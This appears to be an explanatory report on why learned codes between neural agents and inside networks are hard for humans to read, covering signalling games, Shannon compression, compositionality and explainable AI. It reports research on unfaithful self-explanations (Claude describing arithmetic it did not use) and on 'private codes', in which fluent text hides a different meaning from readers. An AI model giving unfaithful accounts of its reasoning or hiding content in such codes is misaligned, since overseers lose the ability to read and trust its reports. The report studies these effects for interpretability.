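# Why efficient learned communication can be hard for humans to interpret, and how explainable AI has tried to explain it

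## What learned codes and explanations are

Researchers at Facebook trained chatbots to bargain with each other over books, hats and balls, and rewarded them for the deals they struck. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) reports that when both bots in a pair kept learning from that reward, the bots' wording drifted away from English. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that "there was no reward to sticking to English language" (quoted by the fact-checking site Snopes).

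The bots' wording is an example of a learned code, which is any mapping from states to messages or activations that training produced and no person designed. (An activation is the list of numbers that a neural network holds at one point in its computation.) What training aims at is enough to let such a code become hard for people to read. Efficiency, a common explanation, may also contribute, because a system under pressure to succeed drops whatever only a human reader would need. But the best-known line from the Facebook bots repeats the words "to me" over and over, which is not concise.

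### Networks, activations and training

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. As Rita, Michel and colleagues (2024) describe in *Language Evolution with Deep Learning*, every layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum. The results, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer.

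A toy example shows how meaning can become hard to name inside a network. Four numbers stand for red, blue, circle and square, so a red square is (1, 0, 0, 1). Suppose the first layer has two units, with weights (0.5, −0.3, 0.2, 0.9) and (−0.7, 0.4, 0.1, 0.2), and a non-linear function that turns negative sums into zero. For the red square, the first unit computes 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4, and the second computes −0.7 + 0.2 = −0.5, which becomes 0. The activation is therefore (1.4, 0). A blue square gives (0.6, 0.6), a red circle (0.7, 0) and a blue circle (0, 0.5). All four shapes are still distinct, so later layers can tell them apart. But the two new numbers don't match named properties as the inputs did. English has no word, for example, for the mixture of red and square that raises the first number.

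Nobody chooses the weights by hand. Where the designers have the right answers, they define a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from those answers. An algorithm called gradient descent then works out how the loss responds to each weight, and shifts all of them a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Repeated over many batches of examples, this is most of what "training" means.

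Reinforcement learning trains a model using a score for the outcome, without needing correct answers. Facebook's announcement of the bargaining bots describes how the agent received a reward at the end of a dialogue, based on the deal it made. The training algorithm passed that reward back through every word the agent had produced, making choices that led to high rewards more likely.

Neither target measures whether humans can interpret what is learned. A loss of this kind compares the output with the right answer, so the activations in between affect it only through the output. The reward in a communication game, as Rita and colleagues write it, depends on what each agent observed and what the receiving agent did, not directly on the message. Any two codes that lead to the same actions therefore earn the same reward, whether or not a person could follow them.

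Designers can make a model's output readable to humans, for example by training a language model to predict human writing. This training does not require the model's internal activations to be readable. The AI company Anthropic writes in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies its Claude models learn in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers."

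### The sender-receiver game

Emergent communication is signalling that agents develop because it earns reward, without being taught a language. Researchers usually study it with the sender-receiver game, also called the signalling game, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 work.

A simple example has four objects (a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square) and four symbols, A to D. The sender, a neural network, gets the red square as its input. Its weights turn that input into a probability for each symbol, at first all close to a quarter, and it draws C at random from these probabilities. The receiver, a second network, gets C and the four objects as its input. It has not yet learned to link C to any object, so its chance of picking the red square is one in four. If it picks the red square, both networks get a reward of 1. Otherwise they get 0.

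The sender's weights then change by

η × (reward − average reward) × gradient of log p(C | red square)

and the receiver's weights change by a matching rule for the object it picked. The gradient points in the direction that makes C more probable when the sender sees a red square. With an average reward of 0.25 at the start, a lucky success multiplies it by 0.75, and C becomes more probable. A failure multiplies it by −0.25, and C becomes slightly less probable. Over thousands of rounds the lucky accidents pile up into a convention. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, stress that the messages mean nothing at the beginning: repeated trials and the pressure to succeed supply all the meaning they ever have.

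Four symbols can stand for four objects in 24 one-to-one ways, and all 24 earn the full reward. An observer who saw the objects and symbols side by side could still write out the dictionary in minutes. Richer inputs make that harder. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe an early version with photographs, in which the sender saw two pictures from about 500 categories, say a dog and a car, and sent one symbol to show which was the target. The agents only had to tell the two pictures apart, so they did not need a symbol that means "dog". Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the agents might succeed with as few as two symbols by comparing the average brightness of patches in the two images. In that case, an observer could not translate the symbols into category names.

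How much information a message must contain depends on whether the receiver is given a set of candidates to choose from. If the only candidates are a red square and a blue circle, a symbol for the colour is enough. The survey *Emergent Language* (2024) uses the term "referential game" only for versions with a set of candidates. In what it calls a reconstruction game, the receiver has no candidates and must rebuild the object from the message, so the message must convey both colour and shape.

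### Where learned codes occur

Messages between agents are the easiest learned codes to notice because people can record them. A message may be discrete (a symbol or string of symbols) or continuous (a vector of numbers). The bargaining bots sent discrete messages made of English words, which were puzzling largely because familiar words were used in new ways. Batra gave the example of a speaker who says "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item.

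Activations inside a single network are also a code, although no agent sends them. One layer produces them and the next layer uses them, and the two layers adjust to each other during training, much as a sender and a receiver do. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information about a language model's computations, but opaque to human readers because they are lists of raw numbers.

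The border between messages and activations is thinner than it looks. Lazaridou and Baroni observe that a continuous vector passing from one agent to another amounts to one more activation layer, in a larger network that contains both agents. A discrete symbol restores the separation. The error signal cannot flow straight back through a choice between A and B, so each agent has to learn from the reward alone and treat its partner as part of the environment. (Some training methods get round this by approximating the symbols with continuous values.)

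Learned codes can also look like ordinary text when one module passes text to another during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built such a pair to explain language models. A verbalizer writes a description of an activation, and a reconstructor rebuilds the activation from the description alone. This is in effect a reconstruction game, scored by the distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The text affects the score only through the reconstructor, so, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, the objective does not require the text to be readable or even related in meaning to the activation. They rely on how they initialise the two modules, and on an added penalty, to keep the descriptions in intelligible English.

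Intelligible English can still be false. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a storm at sea" whenever an activation stood for a sale of apples, and the reconstructor had learned to undo the swap. The reconstructor would rebuild the activation accurately even though the sentence was false. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, calls such wording a private code, and found it in all five standard training runs of a small experiment. The experiment drew its texts from fixed templates, so the true content of every activation was known exactly. The result shows that private codes can arise, but the setting is too artificial to tell us much about how common they are in verbalizers for full-size models. Private codes are the most deceptive of the learned codes because readers can see that a vector needs deciphering, but may not realize that a fluent sentence does too.

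### What explainable AI explains

Explainable AI is the field that develops methods for showing people why an AI system produced a particular output. Some writers distinguish explainability from interpretability, but Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the two words interchangeably in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. The difference does not matter for this report.

Explaining a program's decisions was easier when people wrote its rules. MYCIN, an experimental 1970s program for diagnosing bacterial infections of the blood, used such rules and could list the ones that had contributed to a diagnosis. A trained neural network contains no such list. By the 1990s researchers were asking whether they could extract rules from networks after training, and they have worked on versions of that question since.

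The kind of explanation needed depends on the question. In the game with the coloured shapes, someone might ask why the receiver picked the red square in a particular round. One answer is an attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to that decision. Someone else might ask what a component, such as the first number in the sender's activation, responds to across all possible inputs. Explaining what the message C means requires looking at both when the sender produces it and what the receiver does with it, and the two may not match perfectly. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. For example, an attribution might show that C was decisive in the receiver's choice without showing what C means.

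Some researchers use post-hoc methods, which try to explain a finished system, while others try to design systems that people can read from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting the claim that a system is "inherently interpretable" without checking it. Their example is attention, a mechanism in many language models that gives different weights to different words of the input. Attention had a reputation as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflect the model's reasoning.

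### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the system computed, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Jacovi and Goldberg complained in 2020 that many papers conflated the two or did not state which one they were measuring.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong even when the method it describes is valid. When asked how it had worked out that 36 + 59 is 95, Claude described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the 1. Anthropic's researchers traced the model's internal computation and found that it had instead used two parallel paths. One produced a rough estimate of the total, the other worked out the last digit precisely, and the two combined to give 95.

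Anthropic tentatively attributes the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do sums without such a guide. Training therefore gave the explanation and the calculation different targets, and nothing forced them to agree. Anthropic adds that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. So the two paths are probably an incomplete account of how the model adds, though they are much better supported than the model's explanation that it carries the 1.

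Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the program's real reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because believing it has legal consequences. The judge also has no easy way to tell that the explanation is unfaithful. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers have to test faithfulness through proxies, and the results can vary between tasks and models.

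## Why compression removes what an outside reader relies on

A code that uses as few symbols as possible looks like random noise to anyone without the codebook. This result comes from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. It is the best reason to suspect that efficiency makes learned codes hard to read, but it is only part of the explanation.

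### The shortest code looks random

Suppose a sender has four possible meanings to convey. A has probability 1/2, B has 1/4, and C and D have 1/8 each. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to say which of the possible outcomes occurred:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The quantity −log₂ p is 1 bit for A, 2 bits for B, and 3 bits for C or D. Weighting each by its probability gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75 bits.

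Shannon's source coding theorem makes entropy a hard limit. If the receiver must always be able to recover the meaning, no code can average fewer bits than the entropy. A sender who encodes long runs of meanings together can get as close to that limit as they like. In this example a simple code reaches it exactly:

| Meaning | Probability | Shortest code | Fixed-length code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 00 |
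| B | 1/4 | 10 | 01 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 10 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 11 |

The shortest code averages 1.75 bits per meaning. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends. The sender transmits A B A C as 0100110.

Every bit in this stream is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever came before it, so the stream is statistically indistinguishable from tosses of a fair coin. The first bit for each meaning is 0 if the meaning is A, which happens half the time. If it is 1, the next bit separates B from C and D, which together are as likely as B. A third bit, if there is one, separates C from D, which are equally likely.

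With such a code, the receiver cannot tell when an error has occurred. If noise flips the first bit, the receiver gets 1100110 and decodes it as C A C, which looks like any other message but contains three meanings instead of the original four.

A reader without the codebook has no pattern to start from. Suppose this reader knows how common each meaning is but tries the mirror-image codebook, in which A is 1, B is 01, C is 001 and D is 000. They would read 0100110 as B C A, with a 0 left over to start the next codeword. Over a long stream, the wrong codebook would produce A half the time, B a quarter of the time, and C and D an eighth of the time each. These are the right frequencies, so counting how often each meaning appears would not reveal the mistake.

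The fixed-length code is easier to break. It uses 2 bits for every meaning, and about 69% of its bits are zeros. Half of its two-bit codewords are 00, so a reader who knows that A is the most common meaning can find it by counting. The extra quarter of a bit per meaning is redundancy, the part of a message that a reader could predict from the rest.

All this applies to a reader who has only the messages, not to one who can also see what the sender saw.

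### Why English is easier to break

English is far from fully compressed. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Shannon estimated its redundancy by asking people to guess a text one character at a time, telling them the right answer after each guess. In one passage, the guesser got 89 of 129 characters right. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

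In a version where the guesser knew the preceding 100 characters, the first guess was right 80 times out of 100. Shannon calculated that each character then carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, compared with about 4.76 bits if all 27 characters (26 letters and the space) were equally likely and independent. He estimated the redundancy of ordinary literary English at roughly 75%.

Language models can play the same game using far more context than a person could. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) tested four models on text from the web. With 100 characters of context, the results fell within Shannon's bounds, but the predictions kept improving up to about 10,000 characters. Shannon's estimate of 75% therefore probably understates how predictable long texts are.

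Spelling and grammar explain only part of the redundancy in text. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language*, Zhong, Sivan and colleagues (2026) used language models to divide stories into coherent parts, then divided those parts again, down to single words. A simple mathematical model of such nested divisions, with at most four parts at each level, has an entropy of about 3.6 bits per token (a word or piece of a word), close to the 3.7 or so measured for the stories. The two figures could agree for other reasons, but the match suggests that much of the redundancy comes from how a text develops its ideas. Human readers have expectations about this development, as they do about spelling and grammar.

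Codebreakers depend on the same redundancy. In a simple substitution cipher, each letter stands for another, which allows about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, so specifying one takes about 88 bits. Most wrong keys turn the ciphertext into gibberish, so the codebreaker can reject them. The textbook *Cryptography* uses the term "unicity distance" for the length of ciphertext at which the expected number of wrong but plausible keys falls to zero. If English is 75% redundant, each letter supplies about 3.5 bits of evidence, and about 25 letters are enough in principle to identify the key. Without redundancy, the letters would supply no evidence, and no amount of ciphertext would reveal the key.

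An outside reader of a learned code is worse off than this codebreaker, who at least knows that the hidden text is English. Redundancy alone doesn't make up for that missing knowledge. The Facebook bots' repeated "to me" was highly predictable, but an observer could not work out from the pattern what it stood for.

### What the receiver already knows

Shannon also used the guessing game to make a shorter version of a text. He put a dash wherever the guesser had been right and kept only the characters the guesser had missed. "The room was not very light a small oblong" became:

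`----ROO------NOT-V-----I------SM----OBL---`

He pointed out that this text of dashes and letters holds as much information as the original if the receiver has an exact twin of the guesser. The twin makes the same guesses, keeps those marked with a dash, and replaces the others with the letters given. Other readers can recover the original only as far as their guesses match the guesser's.

Shared surroundings can do the same job as a shared way of guessing. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, prove that an efficient code will look ambiguous out of context. They write H[M] for the uncertainty about the meaning, and H[M|C] for the average uncertainty that remains once the receiver knows the context. If the context is at all informative about the meaning, then

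H[M] > H[M|C]

An efficient sender supplies only the information that the receiver still needs given the context. Anyone who reads the message without that context has more uncertainty to resolve, and the source coding theorem rules out resolving it with so few bits.

If the four objects in the sender-receiver game (red and blue circles and squares) are equally likely, identifying one takes 2 bits. But if both agents can see that everything on the table is red, they need only 1 bit, for the shape. The same symbol can then mean a red square in one round and a blue square in another. *Context-dependent communication under environmental constraints* (2023) describes agents that learned a code of this kind. When the objects in each context always had the same colour, and the sender could see the receiver's context, the agents stopped encoding colour. When the objects were random, their signals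 depended little on context.

The proof assumes that the speaker and the listener have the same code, or nearly the same, and can use the context equally well. Piantadosi and colleagues and *Ambiguity in language networks* (2014) both note that not every ambiguous code is a good one. A code could leave out something that the context does not supply, and then the listener, like an outside reader, would be unable to work out the meaning.

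Human languages seem to exploit ambiguity. Piantadosi and colleagues predicted that languages would reuse words that are easy to say and process, such as "run". They found that shorter and more frequent word forms had more meanings in English, German and Dutch. Outsiders can usually cope with this ambiguity because much of the context is in the text itself. *Speakers Fill Lexical Semantic Gaps with Context* (2020) found that speakers make the context more informative when they use an ambiguous word. A log of messages between two agents may lack this context, because the meaning could depend on an image or a sensor reading that only the agents received.

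### What makes no difference to the receiver's action

A sender can also leave out information that would not change what the receiver does. Suppose the receiver takes one action for A and the same other action for B, C and D. The sender now needs only 1 bit per message, down from 1.75. The message no longer contains the 0.75 bits that distinguished B, C and D, so even a reader with the codebook and the full context could not recover that information.

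This loss can mislead someone trying to translate the code, who might ask whether a symbol means B or C when the agents have never needed to distinguish them. Researchers proved in 2026 that an optimal message tracks the receiver's advantage, meaning how much better one action is than the alternatives.

### Human languages are efficient too

Efficiency alone does not make a code unreadable. Although English is redundant as a sequence of letters, human languages are close to a theoretical optimum in how they divide meanings into words.

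The best evidence is about colour. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) analysed how speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, and added similar data for English. A language with a single word covering all colours would be easy to use but useless for telling them apart, while one with 330 colour words would be precise but need a very complex vocabulary.

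The researchers described this trade-off using the information bottleneck, a method for compressing one variable while keeping as much information as possible about another. In their version, the best vocabulary minimises

I(M; W) − β I(W; U)

Here M is the meaning the speaker has in mind, W is the word, and U is the colour. The symbol I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one variable provides about another. The first term measures the complexity of the vocabulary, meaning how much detail its words carry about the speaker's meaning. The second measures its accuracy, meaning how much the listener can learn about the colour from a word. The number β sets the weight given to accuracy relative to complexity.

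Each meaning in the model is a probability distribution centred on one colour chip, because people can't perfectly distinguish neighbouring shades. Confusing two similar reds is therefore a small error, while confusing red with green is a large one. When β is 1, the best vocabulary has a single word. As β rises, new colour categories split off, and the best vocabularies for successive values of β trace a curve that marks the limit of what any language can achieve.

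Real languages lay close to this curve, at values of β averaging about 1.03. They fell short of the optimum by an average of 0.18 on the study's measure of inefficiency, compared with 0.70 under an earlier definition of efficiency that measured complexity by the number of colour terms. The new model also predicted the fuzzy borders between colour words, where speakers of the same language disagree about what to call a chip.

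To check whether any sensible vocabulary would score well on such a test, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 artificial variants of each language by shifting its whole system of colour words around the spectrum. About 93% of the languages scored better than all of their variants, and the rest scored better than most. This is strong evidence that the match is not just a product of the scoring method.

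One weakness of the study is that the researchers used the naming data itself to estimate how often people need to talk about each colour. To guard against circularity, they tested the model on languages they had left out of the estimate. When they assumed that all colours were equally common, the average shortfall rose only to 0.24. A bigger weakness is that the model predicts an early word for yellow, whereas the simplest real systems have words for black, white and red.

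*Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* later reproduced the main finding with a new implementation, and noted that languages cluster towards the simpler end of the curve. According to *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026), researchers have since applied the method to grammatical person, tense, and words such as "this" and "that".

A learned code can be efficient and still divide the world in roughly the way people do. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to play a colour-discrimination game. The networks' colour words balanced accuracy and complexity much as human languages do. This balance depended on making the networks communicate in discrete symbols, which limited how much detail they could send.

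People can make sense of an efficient colour vocabulary because its accuracy is judged by human colour perception. Zaslavsky and colleagues built the meanings in their model from measurements of human colour vision, and scored words by how well a listener could recover the colour. The formula does not require human measurements. If the meanings came from a sensor that also detected infrared, the most efficient words might mark differences that people cannot see.

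Human limits also affect which codes are efficient for people to use. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, simulated codes that minimise predictive information, which is how much the earlier part of a sequence helps predict the later part. These codes split messages into groups of nearly independent features, much as human sentences split into words. Minimising predictive information is a different goal from making messages as short as possible, and it produces structure that people recognise.

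Redundancy can be efficient. Pilots say "Alpha" and "Bravo" instead of "A" and "B" because longer words are easier to recognise over a noisy radio link. People also mention details that aren't strictly needed, such as the colour of an object that is the only one of its kind in view. *The role of pragmatic mechanisms in referential communication and categorization* cites recent proposals that the extra words help listeners find the object sooner.

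A code becomes hard for people to read when it is efficient for a receiver with different knowledge or senses, for a task that ignores distinctions people care about, or in a context that outsiders cannot see. Efficiency alone does not make it unreadable. Two agents that always train together on one task, over a noiseless channel, may meet all these conditions at once, and they never have to communicate with anyone else.

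## Why agents trained by reward settle on arbitrary codes, and whether those codes work better

A reward for success does not favour one working code over another, and nearly all working codes would look arbitrary to a person. Other pressures, such as having to teach the code to new partners, can push agents towards codes with more structure. The best-controlled comparison so far found no task in which arbitrary codes worked better than human-designed ones, although some people expect them to.

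### Almost all working codes are arbitrary

Suppose a sender has to identify one of 16 objects, which come in four colours and four shapes. Each message consists of two symbols, and there are four symbols (A to D), so there are also 16 possible messages. A code is free of errors if every object has its own message. The first object can take any of the 16 messages, the next any of the remaining 15, and so on, which gives

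16! = 16 × 15 × … × 1 ≈ 2.1 × 10¹³

error-free codes, all of which earn the full reward.

A person would probably use one position for colour and the other for shape, so that AC might mean a red circle and AD a red square. Such a code is compositional, meaning that each symbol stands for one property whatever the other symbol is. There are two ways to assign colour and shape to the positions, 4! ways to match symbols to colours, and 4! ways to match them to shapes:

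2 × 4! × 4! = 1,152

That is about one in 18 billion of the error-free codes. The counting formulas come from *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020). With only two colours, two shapes and two symbols, 8 of the 24 error-free codes are compositional, so the share shrinks quickly as objects become more varied.

The remaining codes are holistic to some degree. If a code is fully holistic, someone who has worked out 15 of the 16 messages can get the last one only by elimination. A few well-chosen examples would be enough to work out a compositional code.

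These counts are not probabilities, because training does not draw codes at random. Some codes may be easier for networks to learn than others. But if agents end up with a structured code, something other than the reward must have favoured it.

### What agents do when they are free to choose

In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) built a question-and-answer game around 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles (such as dotted or solid). One agent, the answerer, saw an object, and the other, the questioner, had to find out two of its attributes, such as its colour and style. Each agent sent one symbol per round for two rounds, and then the questioner guessed. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and tested them on the rest.

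| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers earlier rounds | Both attributes right on new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

In all three versions, the agents made no mistakes on the objects they trained on. With 64 symbols each, the answerer mostly ignored the questions and used its two symbols as a serial number for the object. Some objects had several serial numbers. For example, 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1 both meant a red filled triangle. New objects had no agreed number, so the agents usually failed on them.

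The questioning agent's first symbol specified which two attributes it needed. The answering agent's two symbols together identified one of the 16 possible pairs of values, and neither symbol meant anything on its own. With three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, it would seem more natural to have one question per attribute and one answer per value.

A readable code appeared when the researchers cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. The questioner now used X to ask for colour, Y for shape and Z for style, and the answer 1 to X always meant blue. Without a memory, the answerer could not tell which round it was in, so it could not change a symbol's meaning from one round to the next. Because the researchers changed the vocabulary and the memory together, it is hard to say how much each mattered. The test set also had only about 13 objects.

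Photographs give agents even more ways to succeed. In the photograph game described earlier, they could in principle have identified the target by comparing brightness. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) found strong evidence that agents do rely on such low-level properties. They rebuilt the game with images from 463 categories and measured how similar each pair of images was in the input, in the sender's activations, and in the receiver's. The input came from a network trained to recognise objects, so it already placed similar objects close together.

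In successful runs, the agents came to represent pictures much as each other did, but moved away from the categories that people would use. The sender's similarities between pictures correlated with the receiver's at 0.98, but each agent's correlated with the input's at only 0.33. Two pictures of avocados had a similarity of 0.82 in the input and −0.27 in the sender. The similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 in the input to 0.94 in the sender.

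Bouchacourt and Baroni then replaced the photographs with random noise. Agents that had trained only on photographs still picked the right image 95% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The game's inventors had designed a harder version to encourage the agents to communicate about concepts. In that version, the sender and receiver saw different photographs of the same two categories. Agents trained on it still scored 87% on noise. When the researchers swapped which noise image was the target, the sender's most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. This suggests that a symbol expressed a comparison between the two images, and so had no fixed translation such as "dog".

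### What pushes agents towards structured codes

Limits on agents' memory are one such pressure, as Kottur and colleagues' last version suggests. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) summarises a related finding by Resnick and colleagues. A channel that is too narrow cannot carry a compositional code, but networks with too much capacity can memorise a separate message for every object.

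Dividing the input among several senders can also make a compositional code more likely. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026), two senders that each saw some of the frames of a scene developed a compositional code in 54% of runs, and four senders did so in all 80 runs. A single sender with as many possible messages as the four combined developed one in only 7 of 20 runs. This is probably because a sender that sees only part of a scene cannot name the whole scene.

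*Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2020) found that agents don't need a compositional code to describe new combinations, such as a blue circle when they have trained only on blue squares and red circles. The receivers had to reconstruct objects with two to four attributes, each with between 4 and 100 possible values. When the range of objects was large enough, the agents handled new combinations almost perfectly.

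To find out whether their codes were compositional, the researchers used several measures, including one for how far each position in a message is devoted to a single attribute:

score = average over positions of [I(s; a₁) − I(s; a₂)] / H(s)

Here s is the symbol in a given position, and a₁ and a₂ are the attributes it gives the most and second-most information about. As before, I is mutual information and H is entropy. The score is 1 if every position depends on one attribute alone, and close to 0 if every position mixes attributes evenly.

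Success on new combinations was significantly related to any measure of structure in only 4 of 141 settings. In one setting, codes that were more than 98% accurate on new combinations had structure scores from 0.02 to 0.72. But of the codes that scored above 0.5, 90% did well on new combinations. Structured codes seem to handle new combinations reliably, though networks can also handle them without structure.

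Chaabouni and colleagues analyzed an only partly structured code that used three symbols to describe two attributes with 100 values each. The receiver could identify one attribute 89% of the time from the third symbol alone, and the other 68% of the time from the second alone. The first symbol was almost useless by itself, but adding it to either of the others resolved the remaining ambiguity and raised accuracy on that symbol's attribute to 100%. Someone who had translated the second and third symbols would understand most of the code but still have no translation for the first.

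Some tasks do expose a code's lack of structure. In *The emergence of numerical representations in communicating artificial agents*, Mihai, Weber and Franzon (2026) trained agents to communicate quantities. The agents were precise about quantities they had seen in training, but for unseen ones they typically reused the symbol for the largest quantity from training.

New listeners create a stronger pressure toward structured codes, because these are usually quicker to learn. Chaabouni and colleagues froze trained senders and paired them with untrained receivers. The more compositional the code, the faster the new receivers learned it, with correlations of up to 0.87.

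Ren and colleagues built this pressure into training, using a method called iterated learning. Every generation starts with an untrained sender and an untrained receiver:

1. The new sender studies examples of its predecessor's messages for a limited time, and the new receiver then practises with this sender.
2. The pair plays the game for reward, which weeds out ambiguous messages.
3. The sender labels every object, and these labels become the examples for the next generation.

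An agent that studies a code briefly learns its regular patterns before its exceptions, so each sender's code tends to be slightly more structured than the one it learned from. These small gains add up over 80 generations. In rounds with the 8 of 64 objects held back from training, agents trained with replacement succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 13.6% for agents trained without it.

How structured the final code is depends on how long each generation studies its predecessors' code. Ren and colleagues measured structure by checking whether similar objects had similar messages, on a scale where a compositional code scores 1. The final codes scored about 0.94 after 1,500 to 2,000 rounds of study per generation. They scored 0.84 with 8,000 rounds, because senders had time to copy the irregularities too, and 0.20 with 100 rounds, because senders learned almost nothing from their predecessors.

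How new listeners arrive also seems to matter. Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, found that the code became easier to teach when each newcomer was the only listener or one of two. With ten listeners, replaced one at a time, success fell only to about 82% at each change, so the sender had less reason to alter its code, and ease of teaching improved less.

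The link between structure and ease of learning does not always hold. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) tested it with hand-made codes in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*. According to *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages* (2022), they found that a non-compositional code sometimes let networks handle new objects better than a compositional one did. Still, the effect of passing a language between generations has been seen beyond small networks trained from scratch. *From Signals to Structure* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models passed on an invented language in this way. The language began with a signal for each object that could not be broken into meaningful parts, and it gradually became compositional.

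### Success without shared meanings

Two agents can earn the full reward even when they disagree about what their symbols mean. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that switch between sender and receiver. The sender sees whether its environment is red or green. The receiver, in a separate environment, opens or closes a switch. The sender cannot see what the receiver does, and neither agent knows in advance which action goes with which colour.

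Suppose that red requires opening the switch and green requires closing it. Agent 1 sends A for red, and agent 2 responds by opening the switch. Agent 2 sends A for green, and agent 1 responds by closing it. If they use B for the opposite cases, every round succeeds, even though the meaning of A depends on which agent sends it.

Kondylidis and colleagues repeated the experiment 1,000 times, and the average reward reached its maximum. The agents used the symbols in the same way in about 40% of the runs and in opposite ways in another 40%. This difference became visible when a third agent joined. After 10,000 more rounds the average reward was only 0.80, and the groups that had started with opposite meanings were the ones that struggled.

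The problem almost disappeared when three agents learned together from the start and all played with one another. The third agent has to understand both of the others, so those two must send the same symbol for the same colour. The same argument applies to every other pair, so all three send the same symbols. Each agent must also interpret symbols the way the others send them, which is now the same way it sends them. This argument no longer holds if two of the three never play together, and in the experiment the misunderstandings then returned.

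These agents were simple tables of past rewards and observed almost nothing in common, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often such misunderstandings arise elsewhere. But it does show that agents can score perfectly without sharing any meanings.

### Opaque codes can be wasteful

Learned codes can be inefficient, so efficiency does not always explain why they are hard to read. *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2019) describes an example. A speaker network had to identify one of 1,000 inputs to a listener, using up to 30 symbols from an alphabet of 40. Some inputs were much more common than others, as words are in a language. The most common came up 13% of the time, and the rarest a thousand times less often.

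Human languages, like efficient codes, tend to use their shortest forms for the most common meanings, a pattern linguists call Zipf's law of abbreviation. The networks instead used messages close to the maximum length for every input, with the longest messages for the most common ones.

| Code | Average length, weighted by frequency |
|---|---|
| Shortest possible code | 2.29 |
| Common English words, for comparison | 3.68 |
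| Learned code with a penalty on length | 7.22 |
| Learned code without a penalty | 29.40 |

The learned messages were about 13 times longer than necessary. Many repeated the same symbol over and over, as the Facebook bots did with words.

The listener appears to be the reason the messages are long. Untrained speakers showed no tendency to produce long messages, but when the researchers fed the learned messages to untrained listeners, the resulting activations were further apart than those produced by shorter codes. Long messages were therefore easier for a listener to tell apart, and a speaker that isn't penalized for extra symbols has no reason to avoid them. People do have a reason, because longer messages take more time and effort.

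Chaabouni and colleagues then made length costly by changing the loss:

new loss = old loss + α × message length

With α set to 0.5, the average length fell to 7.22, and common inputs got shorter messages than rare ones. The penalty also made training slower, and fewer runs succeeded. When α was too high, the agents did not learn to communicate at all. The experiment used abstract inputs with no colour, shape or other parts, so we can't tell from it whether shorter messages would be easier or harder to interpret. But it does show that agents can settle on an arbitrary code without any pressure to be concise, and that they may have to be trained for efficiency before their codes become efficient.

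### The claim that learned codes work better

A code can use more symbols than it needs and still work well for the task. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) suggests that engineers could treat learned protocols as an upper bound on how well agents can coordinate, and measure hand-designed protocols against them. If that were right, requiring readable communication would usually make agents coordinate less well.

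Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, claims to have measured how much slower agents are when they must use a human-designed code instead of one they learned. Two agents start in fixed corners of a 5 × 5 grid and must stand on a treasure at the same time. Each can send one of four symbols per step. Agents that learned their own code took an average of 28.7 steps, and agents with a fixed, human-designed code took 43.2. Zhang concludes that the learned code fits the way the networks compute, while the designed code imposes a "translation cost".

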